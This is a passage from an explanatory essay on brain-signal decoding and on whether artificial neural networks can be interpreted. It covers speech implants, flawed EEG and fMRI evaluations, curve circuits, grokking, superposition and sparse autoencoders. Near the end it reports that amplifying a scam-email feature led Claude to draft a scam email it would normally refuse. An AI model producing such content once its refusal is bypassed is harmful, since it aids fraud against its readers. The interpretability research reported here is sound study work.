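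This failure to transfer may only mean that the electrodes pick up too little of the signal, so it does not prove that each brain's code is private. Even with a decoder trained on the same person, Adeika and Osuagwu could identify which of five phrases that person was imagining only 31 per cent of the time in the collection where decoding worked best.

### A code that drifts

McNaughton expected to revise his dictionary constantly, and Andrew Schwartz, who was developing prostheses at the University of Pittsburgh, told Horgan that the brain's code for movement was "sort of a moving target". Implants have since confirmed that the recorded signals drift. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* followed two paralysed people who steered a cursor with fixed decoders for 142 and 28 days. Their control got worse as their recorded activity moved away from what the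 decoder had learned. The size of the shift correlated with cursor performance at 0.93 for one person and 0.72 for the other.

This can happen without any change in the brain's code, because electrodes move slightly and lose contact with neurons. Horgan noted in 2004 that an array of 100 electrodes might be in contact with only 50 cells at any moment.

The longest test of a speech implant suggests that drift is a manageable problem. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man in his forties with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech, and when he tries to speak, a program turns the activity they record into text. He used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced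 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. When researchers gave him sentences to say, the program got more than 99 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. It was less accurate in everyday use, where he rated 53 per cent of sentences as completely correct and 26 per cent as mostly correct, and fixed another 13 per cent himself.

Card and colleagues also compared the pattern of activity during speech on different days, using a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. For three of the four groups of electrodes, the measure stayed above 0.6 even when the days were more than 18 months apart. The program corrects for the remaining drift automatically. After five or six sentences on a new day, it begins to learn an adjustment for that day, which it keeps refining while he talks. So McNaughton was right that the dictionary would need constant revision,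 but a computer can do this in the background.

Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026), in *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, likewise followed one person for 25 months, using electrodes on the surface of the brain. Both studies concern speech movements, which people practise all their lives. Neither examined the patterns behind a memory, which may be less stable.

### Speaking without moving

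The man in the study by Card and colleagues was trying to move his mouth. Inner speech is a harder test of the claim that thoughts are private. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied it in that man and three other people with electrodes in the motor cortex. Three of the four had ALS and one had had a stroke. The researchers found that imagining a word produced a fainter version of the activity produced by trying to say it.

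Three of the participants then silently spoke whole sentences shown on a screen while a program decoded them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the program got 14, 24 and 33 per cent of words wrong. Two participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26 and 54 per cent. The lower figure is close to the 23.8 per cent that *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported in 2023 for attempted speech with a vocabulary of the same size. The error rate for attempted speech has since fallen to less than 1 per cent in the best tests.

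Horgan's claim about the "mental telephone" is thus partly refuted. A person can now produce text by thinking about talking, but the text contains many errors, and the researchers chose the sentences in these tests.

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that participants had not been told to produce. One woman had to remember a sequence of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The team could tell better than chance which way each arrow had pointed from activity in the speech area of her motor cortex, presumably because she was repeating words such as "up, right, up" to herself. The effect disappeared when she had to remember only one arrow or copy a drawing made of three lines, although her hand made similar movements. In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes in a grid, and the decoder produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted.

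These thoughts are private, but very simple. When the researchers asked participants to think about a favourite food or a favourite line from a film, the decoder's output was mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The team declined to publish it because they could not tell whether it represented what the person had been thinking. They also found ways to keep inner speech private. In one test, the decoder stayed locked until the user silently said a password, which it detected with 98.75 per cent accuracy.

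Decoding accuracy differs greatly between individuals. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* describes two participants with electrodes in another part of the brain. A program identified which of eight words they were silently saying 79 per cent of the time for one participant and 23 per cent for the other, when guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Two people are too few to tell whether their codes differed or the electrodes were better placed in one of them.

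Other people's data can help to decode inner speech. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes a program that first learns general patterns from unlabelled recordings of many brains, then adjusts to one person. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that the shared recordings total 367 hours and come from both humans and monkeys. After adjustment, the program got 6.35 per cent of words wrong for one participant's attempted speech and 4.06 per cent for another's. The shared recordings helped even more with imagined speech, for which there are few labelled examples, and they helped more than training on the same person's attempted speech. If each person's inner speech used a unique code, recordings from other brains should have helped less than recordings from the person's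 own.

### The wedding song

None of this directly tests Delgado's claim. A decoder that recovers a story recovers something shared by everyone who heard it. The same applies to *Mind captioning*, which generated written descriptions from people's brain activity. Even when activity in the brain's language areas was excluded, the descriptions identified the right video out of 100 almost half the time. But they described what the video showed, and the test did not cover what the video reminded anyone of.

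In a few cases, researchers have come closer to decoding personal memories. In the experiment with cameras, they could tell which photographs came from a participant's own life, but this shows only that she recognised a scene, not what she remembered about it. Horgan described a neuron in one epilepsy patient that fired for three very different pictures of Bill Clinton and for none of the other images shown. A researcher monitoring that neuron might be able to tell when the patient was thinking of Clinton, but would not learn her opinion of him.

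Alignment can't directly capture a private association of Ben's, because a converter learned from films captures only what his brain has in common with Anna's, and a private association is one that Anna doesn't share. It may still be possible to infer the association. Suppose a song makes Ben think of his wedding. Only Ben links that song to the wedding, but his brain may represent weddings much as Anna's does. A decoder trained on Anna could then produce text about a wedding while Ben was listening, and an observer who knew what song was playing could infer the link.

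Researchers could test whether personal associations can be decoded by playing the same songs to many people, asking each of them afterwards what the songs had brought to mind, and checking whether the decoder's output for a person matched that person's notes better than other people's. None of the studies described here did this, so the claim that such associations cannot be decoded has not been refuted, although the argument from life history gives little reason to expect it to hold. Delgado made a stronger claim, that no technology would ever discern *all* the memories and meanings that a perception arouses. Like the broadest reading of Tallis's claim, this cannot be tested.

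## How much of the apparent success is real decoding?

A decoder refutes a claim of impossibility only if the information in its output came from the brain. Many recent decoders include a language model or an image generator, which adds prior expectations about what sentences or images are likely. If those expectations are strong enough, the decoder can produce a grammatical sentence or a sharp picture from almost no brain information, much as a phone can suggest the next word without access to its owner's thoughts.

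### Fluent output from noise

Suppose a decoder has to work out which of ten sentences a woman is hearing. Its language model gives "I want to go home" a probability of 28 per cent and each of the other nine sentences 8 per cent. She hears "The dog is asleep", and the brain signal recorded is 20 times as likely if she is hearing that sentence as if she is hearing any of the others. The dog sentence has a weight of 20 × 0.08 = 1.6, while the other nine have a combined weight of 0.28 + 8 × 0.08 = 0.92. The decoder therefore gives the dog sentence a probability of 1.6/2.52, or 63 per cent, and correctly chooses it.

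Now someone replaces the brain signal with noise, which is equally likely whatever she hears. Only the prior is left, so the decoder answers "I want to go home" every time. If she hears each sentence once, the results are:

| Input | Fluent answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Informative signal | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Noise | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Researchers can test whether a decoder is using the signal or only its prior by checking how often it identifies the correct sentence, which fluent output alone doesn't show. They still have to run the decoder on noise instead of assuming that guessing would score 10 per cent. If "I want to go home" made up 28 per cent of the test sentences, a decoder that always chose it would score 28 per cent on noise. A strong prior can also hide real information. If the correct sentence were the one about the dog, with a prior of 0.08, and the signal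 favoured it by only 3 to 1, its weight would be 0.24. The decoder would still choose "I want to go home", which has a weight of 0.28.

*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) explains that realistic pictures are misleading for a similar reason. Suppose 20 per cent of a program's pictures are accurate, and all of those look realistic. If only 5 per cent of the inaccurate ones look realistic, a realistic picture has an 83 per cent chance of being accurate (0.20/0.24). With a modern generator, every picture looks realistic, and the chance falls to 20 per cent.

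### Pictures of familiar things

Shirakawa's team tested two programs that turn fMRI scans into pictures, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and the other called Brain-Diffuser. Both translate the scans into numbers that describe the picture a person saw and its caption, then generate a new picture from those numbers. Their developers used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 scans per person. Shirakawa's team found that the dataset's pictures fall into only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and that the training and test pictures largely share these clusters.

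The team then tried both programs on Deeprecon, a collection whose test pictures come from categories absent from the training set. The output still looked realistic but was much less accurate, and even simple geometric shapes came out as images that looked nothing like them. An older method called iCNN, which does not use captions, worked on both collections.

The translation step explains much of the failure. In a linear translator, every output is a weighted sum of the descriptions in the training set. If those descriptions cover only airplanes and giraffes, the translator can only turn a scan of someone looking at a skier into a mixture of airplane and giraffe. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". When they removed a cluster from training, the translator often placed none of that cluster's pictures correctly.

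A common score, pairwise identification, made the problem hard to see because the program only has to match its output to the right picture rather than one other. Suppose the test pictures come from *k* equally common categories, and the program always recognises the category but nothing else. It guesses only when both pictures are from the same category, so it scores 1 − 1/(2*k*), which is 75 per cent with two categories and 95 per cent with ten. Shirakawa's team set a harder test by comparing each translated caption or image description with the right one and 8,859 from the training set. Brain-Diffuser's descriptions were right almost 0 per cent of the time, while iCNN's did moderately well.

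Takagi and Nishimoto had also generated five images per scan and shown the one closest to the target. When Shirakawa's team scrambled the brain data and selected images in the same way, they still got plausible pictures. In the ten-sentence example, five random guesses would include the right sentence 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 10 per cent for one guess.

Brain-Diffuser's developers had not selected images in this way, and in later work they showed three of five, chosen at random. Shirakawa and his co-authors do not consider the collapse permanent. In their simulations, a translator could handle new clusters after training on enough different ones, and the number it needed grew only in proportion to the number of dimensions in the descriptions. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (2025) argues that sparsity can make it possible to reconstruct new kinds of image even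 with small data sets.

iCNN came from the laboratory of Yukiyasu Kamitani, who co-wrote the critique, so comparisons made elsewhere are useful. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) compiles results from tests in which 500 people chose which of two reconstructions better matched a target. The same program made both reconstructions, one from the target's scan and the other from a different scan, so neither had the advantage of a better generator. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

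| Program | Seen pictures | Imagined pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84% | 78% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80% | 74% |
| iCNN | 75% | 66% |
| MindEye2 | 83% | 57% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 50% | 53% |

Brain-Diffuser's pictures therefore depend on the brain data, even when people are only imagining, but recognising the category could account for much of a high score here too. Takagi and Nishimoto's results did not differ reliably from chance.

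A reanalysis has also weakened a much-publicised 2024 study of imagined pictures by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima. *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study's public code did not consistently match the quality of its showcased images. The main figures came from a single participant. The study also scored its images on the same features that the program adjusted them to match. When Shirakawa's team built images from just one set of those features, identification accuracy stayed at about 75 per cent when measured on that set but fell almost to chance when measured on pixels.

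### Supplying the previous word

Many tests of EEG-to-text programs had a more basic flaw. A language model writes a sentence one word at a time, and its errors build up. Many researchers prevented this during testing by giving the program the correct previous words at every step, a practice called teacher forcing. To decode the last word of "the benefit outweighs the risks", the program receives "the benefit outweighs the" and has to supply only "risks". A language model could often do that without any brain data.

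Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested this using recordings of people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They trained each model once on EEG and once on random numbers, then tested each version on both. The table shows the BART model's BLEU-1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct text.

| Training and test data | With correct previous words | Without them |
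|---|---|---|
| EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| Random numbers | 39.7 | 14.2 |

When given the correct words, the model produced the same garbled version of one film review from EEG as from noise. Without those words, the model trained and tested on EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946" for the same review. Another model, T5, scored about one point higher on EEG than on noise after training on EEG, but this difference is too small to show that the method works.

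*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that DeWave, one such program, used teacher forcing openly, and that DeWave's developers defended it as a way to stop errors accumulating. Teacher forcing does make the task a legitimate test of word prediction, but to show decoding, a program must then do better with real EEG than with noise. The paper also reports that several leading systems still depend on teacher forcing.

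Other researchers have adopted the noise test. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) shows an earlier model, GLIM, producing fluent nonsense from pure noise, and presents a new model whose output deteriorates sharply without a signal, as it should. *Brain-CLIPLM* compares sentences built from decoded keywords with those built from random ones, and attributes its gains to the EEG. A stricter comparison in *EEGHyena2* (2026) is less encouraging. It gave a language model the same opening words as the EEG decoder, but no EEG. The decoder did slightly better on one measure of word order, but the language model recovered slightly more of the remaining content words, though every method recovered fewer than 3 per cent of them.

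### A clock inside the data

Even without teacher forcing, a decoder can use information that did not come from the brain. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, by Dulhan Jayalath and Oiwi Parker Jones, reports such a leak in the method that d'Ascoli and colleagues used to decode words from MEG and EEG. That method takes a three-second window of the recording for each word, timed to the word's start, and decodes all the words in a sentence together. Neighbouring windows overlap. If the second window repeats the first with a shift of 0.2 seconds, the second word began 0.2 seconds after the first, so the first word was probably short, perhaps "the".

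Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recording with an artificial signal but kept the overlaps. The decoder identified the 50 most common words with 22.0 per cent accuracy from the artificial signal and 22.3 per cent from real MEG. When they decoded each word separately, which removes the leak, accuracy was 9.5 per cent for real MEG and 5.8 per cent for the artificial signal. The decoder was still getting some information from the brain, but much less than the original score suggested. Only two of the nine data sets in the original study avoided the problem, because they showed every word for the same length of time. D'Ascoli checked a draft of the critique.

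The pair then built a decoder without the leak and tested it on short sentences such as a patient might say. It chose from 92 words, knew how many words each sentence had, and combined five recordings of each word. They report the kind of controls that every decoder with a language model needs:

| Input to the final stage | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74% |
| Noise and language model | 97% |
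| Shuffled brain data and language model | 88% |
| Correct brain data and language model | 37% |

Shuffling keeps every brain response but pairs it with the wrong word, so the large gap between the last two rows must come from matching the responses to the right words. Noise did worse than no input because it steered the language model away from likely sentences.

For picture decoders, Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose a similar measure. They rerun the decoder with a scan from another trial and calculate how much of the above-chance score disappears. If correct scans score 80 per cent, swapped scans 70 and guessing 50, then 10 of the 30 above-chance points, or one-third, depend on having the right scan. Swapping scans within a category shows whether the decoder recovers more than the category. The three also applied a checklist of ten such safeguards to ten studies of mental imagery. None fully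 reported all ten, though several of the studies predate the concerns behind the list.

### Reading fingers or reading thoughts

Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typed sentences from MEG, does far better on brain data than on artificial signals. The objection is that the brain data reflect movement instead of thought. Lévy and colleagues largely accept this, writing that the decoder "primarily relies on motor representations". A simple classifier was best at telling left-hand from right-hand keystrokes 40 milliseconds after the key went down. The decoder's half-second window also extends past the keystroke, so it can use signals from the movement itself as well as from the planning of it.

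Lévy's team see signs of higher-level thinking in the typing errors. Brain2Qwerty got 65 per cent of mistyped characters wrong, compared with 38 per cent of correctly typed ones. But people hesitate when they make mistakes, and their finger movements may be less typical, so motor signals could explain the difference. The companion study *From Thought to Action* (2025) looked for traces of letters, syllables, words and sentences in the same recordings. Finding such traces would show that the recordings contain information about more than finger movements, but not that Brain2Qwerty uses that information.

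The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that adapting Meta's system for fully paralysed people would mean rebuilding the task around imagined movement. Attempted movement may also work, since another device can turn the brain activity of people with paralysis into text while they attempt to type, according to Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026).

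Inner speech makes it harder to separate decoding movement from decoding thought. Kunz and colleagues decoded inner speech from the motor cortex and identified a "motor-intent" component that distinguishes it from attempted speech. If someone silently says a sentence with no intention of speaking, a decoder that recovers it has read a verbal thought, even if it relies on a faint version of the commands for speech. This result doesn't extend to thoughts that people never put into words.

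### Which verdicts change

The earliest visual results still count as real decoding. The grating decoders had no generator that could invent an answer, and Kay and colleagues identified new photographs from as many as 1,000 candidates. The 2011 film reconstructions need more caution, because Shirakawa and colleagues found that many test frames were nearly identical to training frames. But they found no unusual clustering in a preliminary check of the motion features the film decoder used, so the similarity is a reason to repeat the test with more distinct clips rather than dismiss the result.

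Gallant's prediction that mental images could be decoded still holds, but the evidence comes from recalled pictures. Zhang, Liang and Zhou found no study that had reconstructed a freely invented picture and scored it against a target image, and the figures for imagined pictures combine many trials. Decoders such as ZEBRA that produce realistic pictures for people outside their training data also need testing on categories outside it. Until they pass, they are better evidence that people share codes for kinds of object than that anyone can reconstruct whatever a stranger sees.

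Volunteers could defeat the 2023 story decoder by thinking about something else, even though the language model and the recording they were hearing had not changed. This test is especially useful because the language model's prior alone can't explain why the volunteers' attention mattered. The partial refutations of Farah's and Tallis's claims therefore still hold.

Much of the accuracy of d'Ascoli's method for identifying single heard words from MEG came from timing, so the claim that it can do this needs weakening. MEG recordings still contain usable information about heard speech. Marquardt and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Défossez and co-workers identified the right three-second segment of speech from more than a thousand candidates up to 41 per cent of the time.

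EEG also carries some information about words, because programs do slightly better with real recordings of silent reading than with shuffled ones. But the fluent sentences from teacher-forced EEG programs don't show that anyone can read unrestricted sentences from EEG alone, which remains in doubt.

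## Were neural networks said to be unreadable, and what has since been read?

Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in an artificial neural network, so they can't blame a failure to decode one on poor measurement, as they can with a brain scan. Even so, people have said since at least 1992 that nobody would ever make sense of these numbers. Many others have made the much weaker claim that nobody understands them yet.

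### Unreadable, or merely unread?

David Robinson, who studied how the brain controls eye movements, made one of the earliest strong statements in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992). He wrote that a network's hidden units, which lie between its input and output, would be "largely uninterpretable" and contain only "bits and scraps of signals". Small networks that imitate eye control suggested to him that single units become harder to interpret as the task becomes more complex. He was thinking mainly of brains, and concluded that explaining a real neural network cell by cell was "futile". He left open whether people could understand one at a higher level.

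In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) questioned the "oft-made assertions" that simple linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He complained that researchers seldom defined "interpretable".

The best-known public argument, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), took place that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and was about whether interpretability is necessary. LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, said it was not. He thought testing was what mattered, and pointed out that people took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana replied with the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave those patients more intensive care, so a test on hospital records would have confirmed it. But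 a doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed someone. LeCun's position did not depend on networks being unreadable.

Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like* (2017) reported the stronger view in the same month. Some people, whom the article doesn't name, held that even if we ought to be able to look into a machine's mind, "there is no way for us to get at it". Three days later David Bau, then a doctoral student, took the opposite side in *In Code We Trust?* (2017). He argued that people need rules they can understand, because tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a system's possible inputs. A system that takes in 1,000 bits has 2^1000 possible inputs, or about 10^301. He wrote "I am sure that it is possible" for a deep network to follow such rules, and he made this the topic of his dissertation.

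The weaker claim appears in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024). It describes only what people knew in 2024, not what they could learn. Headlines often make a stronger claim, such as The Conversation's *AI will soon become impossible for humans to comprehend*.

### Too much to summarise

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) made a careful argument that understanding one might be impossible. They accepted that researchers can inspect everything in a network and run any experiment on it, but they doubted whether a description short enough for a person to grasp could also be good enough to work.

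They compared tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable, with Go, where nobody has found such a list. They thought any short list for Go would leave out much of what a strong player uses. Recognising objects is more like Go, because the network has to store many facts about the world that don't follow from any principle. Their example was balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. Other researchers who tried to shrink networks that sort photographs could not readily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the smaller versions were unreadable.

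Lillicrap and Kording wrote that "it may be impossible to meaningfully understand" a network trained on a complex task, and suggested looking for a proof. They added that understanding might eventually be possible, since many things that once seemed impossible had been done. Unusually, they said what would count as success. People would need an intermediate language in which they could write a powerful network directly as ordinary code, without training it.

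Their argument is a strong case against summarizing a network completely, but a much weaker one against understanding it in part. Nobody can compress an encyclopedia into a page, but a reader can learn how the editors arranged it, look up "balloon" and check whether the entry is right. Likewise, a network might contain millions of arbitrary facts but store and retrieve them in a way people can follow.

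Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objected on different grounds in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She wrote that explanations of a black-box model "cannot have perfect fidelity with respect to the original model", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. This is a good reason to distrust the simple stand-in models that many companies fit to a network's outputs. But an explanation that gives the same answers as the network can still be far shorter than a list of its weights, and finding one that could replace the network would be a success.

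In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, collects the objections he usually hears. He says people who claim that interpretability "cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense" usually think that the best models must be the least interpretable. Others think that faithful explanations grow with the system until they are too complicated to be useful. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that we built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. This answers people who think networks are mysterious, but not Lillicrap and Kording, who had already accepted that we have full access to a network and worried about how long an explanation would have to be.

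### Curves in an image network

By 2019, researchers had already read a little from trained weights. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Gonçalves and Welchman trained in 2017 to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye. The network had to match points in one image to points in the other. Gonçalves and Welchman traced its connections and found that it relied mostly on negative weights to suppress wrong matches, rather than positive weights to find right ones.

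A more ambitious project began at OpenAI under Chris Olah. *Zoom In* (Goh, Petrov, Carter, Olah and others, 2020) stated that there were "meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks". It examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Thread* (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues, 2020) put the network's size at around 10,000 neurons.

Their best-studied example was a group of neurons that respond to curves. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how the team found it. For each neuron in the early layers, a program generated the image that made it respond most strongly. The researchers sorted the neurons into families, such as those for lines and colour contrast, and then traced the weights back from the curve neurons to see what fed them. The first layer detects small edges at particular angles. Later layers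 join the edges into lines and slight bends, and then those into curves.

A simplified detector for an arch shows how weights can do this. Suppose it takes input from neurons that detect the angle of any line in each of three places in a row. The detector adds 1 for a rising line on the left, a level line in the middle and a falling line on the right. It subtracts 1 for a line at any other angle. An arch scores 3. A long level line matches only in the middle and scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which the network changes to zero.

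The team used artificial images to test whether the neurons responded to curves in general or only to particular curved objects, such as rims or handles. The neurons responded to a curve whatever its colour and whether or not it was filled in. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand, without any training, using only what the team had learned about the original. *Curve Circuits* (2021) shows that the hand-made neurons responded to curves of many sizes and orientations much as the trained ones did.

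This passed a small-scale version of the test Lillicrap and Kording had proposed a year and a half earlier. The circuit has more than 50,000 parameters, but the team could state its algorithm in a few sentences. However, the circuit contains only around 1 per cent of the network's several million weights, and curves are among the simplest things the network detects. Writing curve neurons by hand is also far short of writing a network that can tell a spaniel from a setter.

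Kästner and Crook's other example, which is of more practical use, is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not revealed this fault, which was the kind Bau feared it would miss. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones predictable.

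### Adding on a clock

MIT Technology Review's article on what nobody knows opens with a puzzling result from OpenAI. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards tried to teach a small language model addition, but it only memorised the sums it had seen. When they accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, the models learned to do new sums. By the time the article appeared, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, had explained what one such network was doing.

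Their network was a transformer, the type used in large language models, but it had only one layer and a little over 200,000 weights. It learned addition modulo 113, in which the count starts again from zero when it reaches 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the possible sums, and it eventually got the rest right.

The network had learned to turn numbers into angles and add the angles. An ordinary clock with twelve hours is easier to follow. Take 8 + 7, which makes 15, or 3 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 7 becomes 210. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine: −0.5 and −0.87 for 240 degrees, −0.87 and −0.5 for 210. It then combines them using two rules from school trigonometry:

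- cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0
- sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

The angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each number by the cosine of the difference between that number's angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer has a difference of zero, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

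On this clock, 2 and 4 come close behind with 0.87. With 113 hours, the neighbours would score 0.998, and a little noise could put one of them ahead. The network reduces this risk by adding up the scores from several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. The table shows what happens with a second clock whose hand moves 150 degrees per hour.

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
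|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads its closest rival by 1 instead of 0.13. Nanda's network used five speeds.

The team tested this account by editing the network. Removing any one of the five speeds from its calculations made the network perform much worse, while removing the other speeds did no harm. A formula with only the five cosine terms accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and made slightly better predictions than the network.

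It also shows that a trained network can have a short description even though its weights look like noise. Lillicrap and Kording could accept that, because they expected good models wherever the subject is simple, and modular addition is very simple. But the result counts against the view that training leaves nothing intelligible behind, since the network learned to use trigonometry without the researchers building it in. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), found that small changes to the design led to a different method for the same sums, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another.

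### Finding the other name

Language models are harder to decode because no formula defines what they should do. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied one narrow skill of GPT-2 small, a model with about 120 million weights. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary".

The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. The team found 26 that mattered for this task. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to turn attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name into the output. To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the activity of all the other heads with their average activity on other sentences, which removes information about who was in the shop. With only these 26 heads intact, the model kept 87 per cent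 of its preference for the right name.

Unlike the clock, this account covers only one kind of sentence among everything GPT-2 can write, and it doesn't fully explain even that.

### More features than neurons

Many neurons don't stand for any one thing. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) calls this polysemanticity and describes it as a major challenge, because a circuit diagram is of little use if each part has several unrelated functions. Robinson had seen something similar in 1992, when he wrote of scraps of signals.

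Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network may need to keep track of more features than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations, instead of its own neuron, and letting the directions overlap slightly. The researchers called this superposition.

In one of their experiments, a tiny network had to pass five features through two neurons and then recover them. When the features were rarely active, training arranged them like the points of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activity points in that feature's direction. If only one feature is active, with a strength of 1, its reading is 1, while its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and changing negative results to zero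 leaves 0.69 for the active feature and zero for the rest.

Superposition fails when too many features are active together. Suppose the first and third are both on. Each pulls the other's reading down to 0.19, which becomes zero after the subtraction, so both signals are lost. The second feature, which lies between them, gets 0.31 from each, for a total of 0.62. The subtraction leaves it at 0.31, although it was never active. But for most things in the world, few features are active at once. A page of text, for example, is seldom about cats, cars, tax law and Arabic poetry at the same time.

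Adding neurons makes room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so a large network could in principle hold many more features than neurons. The experiment showed that training can produce superposition in a toy network whose features the researchers had chosen. Superposition in real language models was still a hypothesis, but it suggested that researchers should look for directions, most of which would be inactive at any given moment.

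### Unmixing the neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for those directions. It receives the activations of one part of a language model, rewrites them as a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

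The first term keeps the list accurate. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets how heavily. Suppose two neurons have activations of 3 and 4. The autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron, with strengths of 3 and 4. If it has a feature that points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), it could use that alone, with a strength of 5. Both lists rebuild the activations exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first list and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

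Researchers don't set the features' meanings in advance; they find out what each feature means afterwards by looking at the passages of text that activate it. The penalty also makes the method slightly understate a feature's strength. In the example, the total loss is lowest when the feature has a strength of 4.95 instead of 5.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model. They extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, including features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and legal language. Most were much easier to interpret than the neurons. When the researchers held the Arabic feature at a high value while the model wrote, it produced Arabic script. When they replaced the layer's real activations with ones rebuilt from the features, the model kept roughly four-fifths of the layer's benefit to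 its predictions.

Many people doubted this would work on a model that anyone used. Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, in other languages and in photographs, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. When they turned up a feature for scam emails, Claude drafted one, which it would normally refuse to do.

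These interventions show that the features affect what the model does. They are cruder than Nanda's edits, because ten times the maximum is far outside normal use. They can show what a feature is able to cause, but not necessarily what the model ordinarily uses it for.

The coverage was also much lower. The autoencoder covered a single point about halfway through the model, where it accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. About two-thirds of its 34 million features were never active in a large sample of text. Claude could name every borough of London, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. The team thought that finding a full set of features might take far more computing power than training Claude had. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, reported a similar shortfall with GPT-4. When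 its activations were passed through an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

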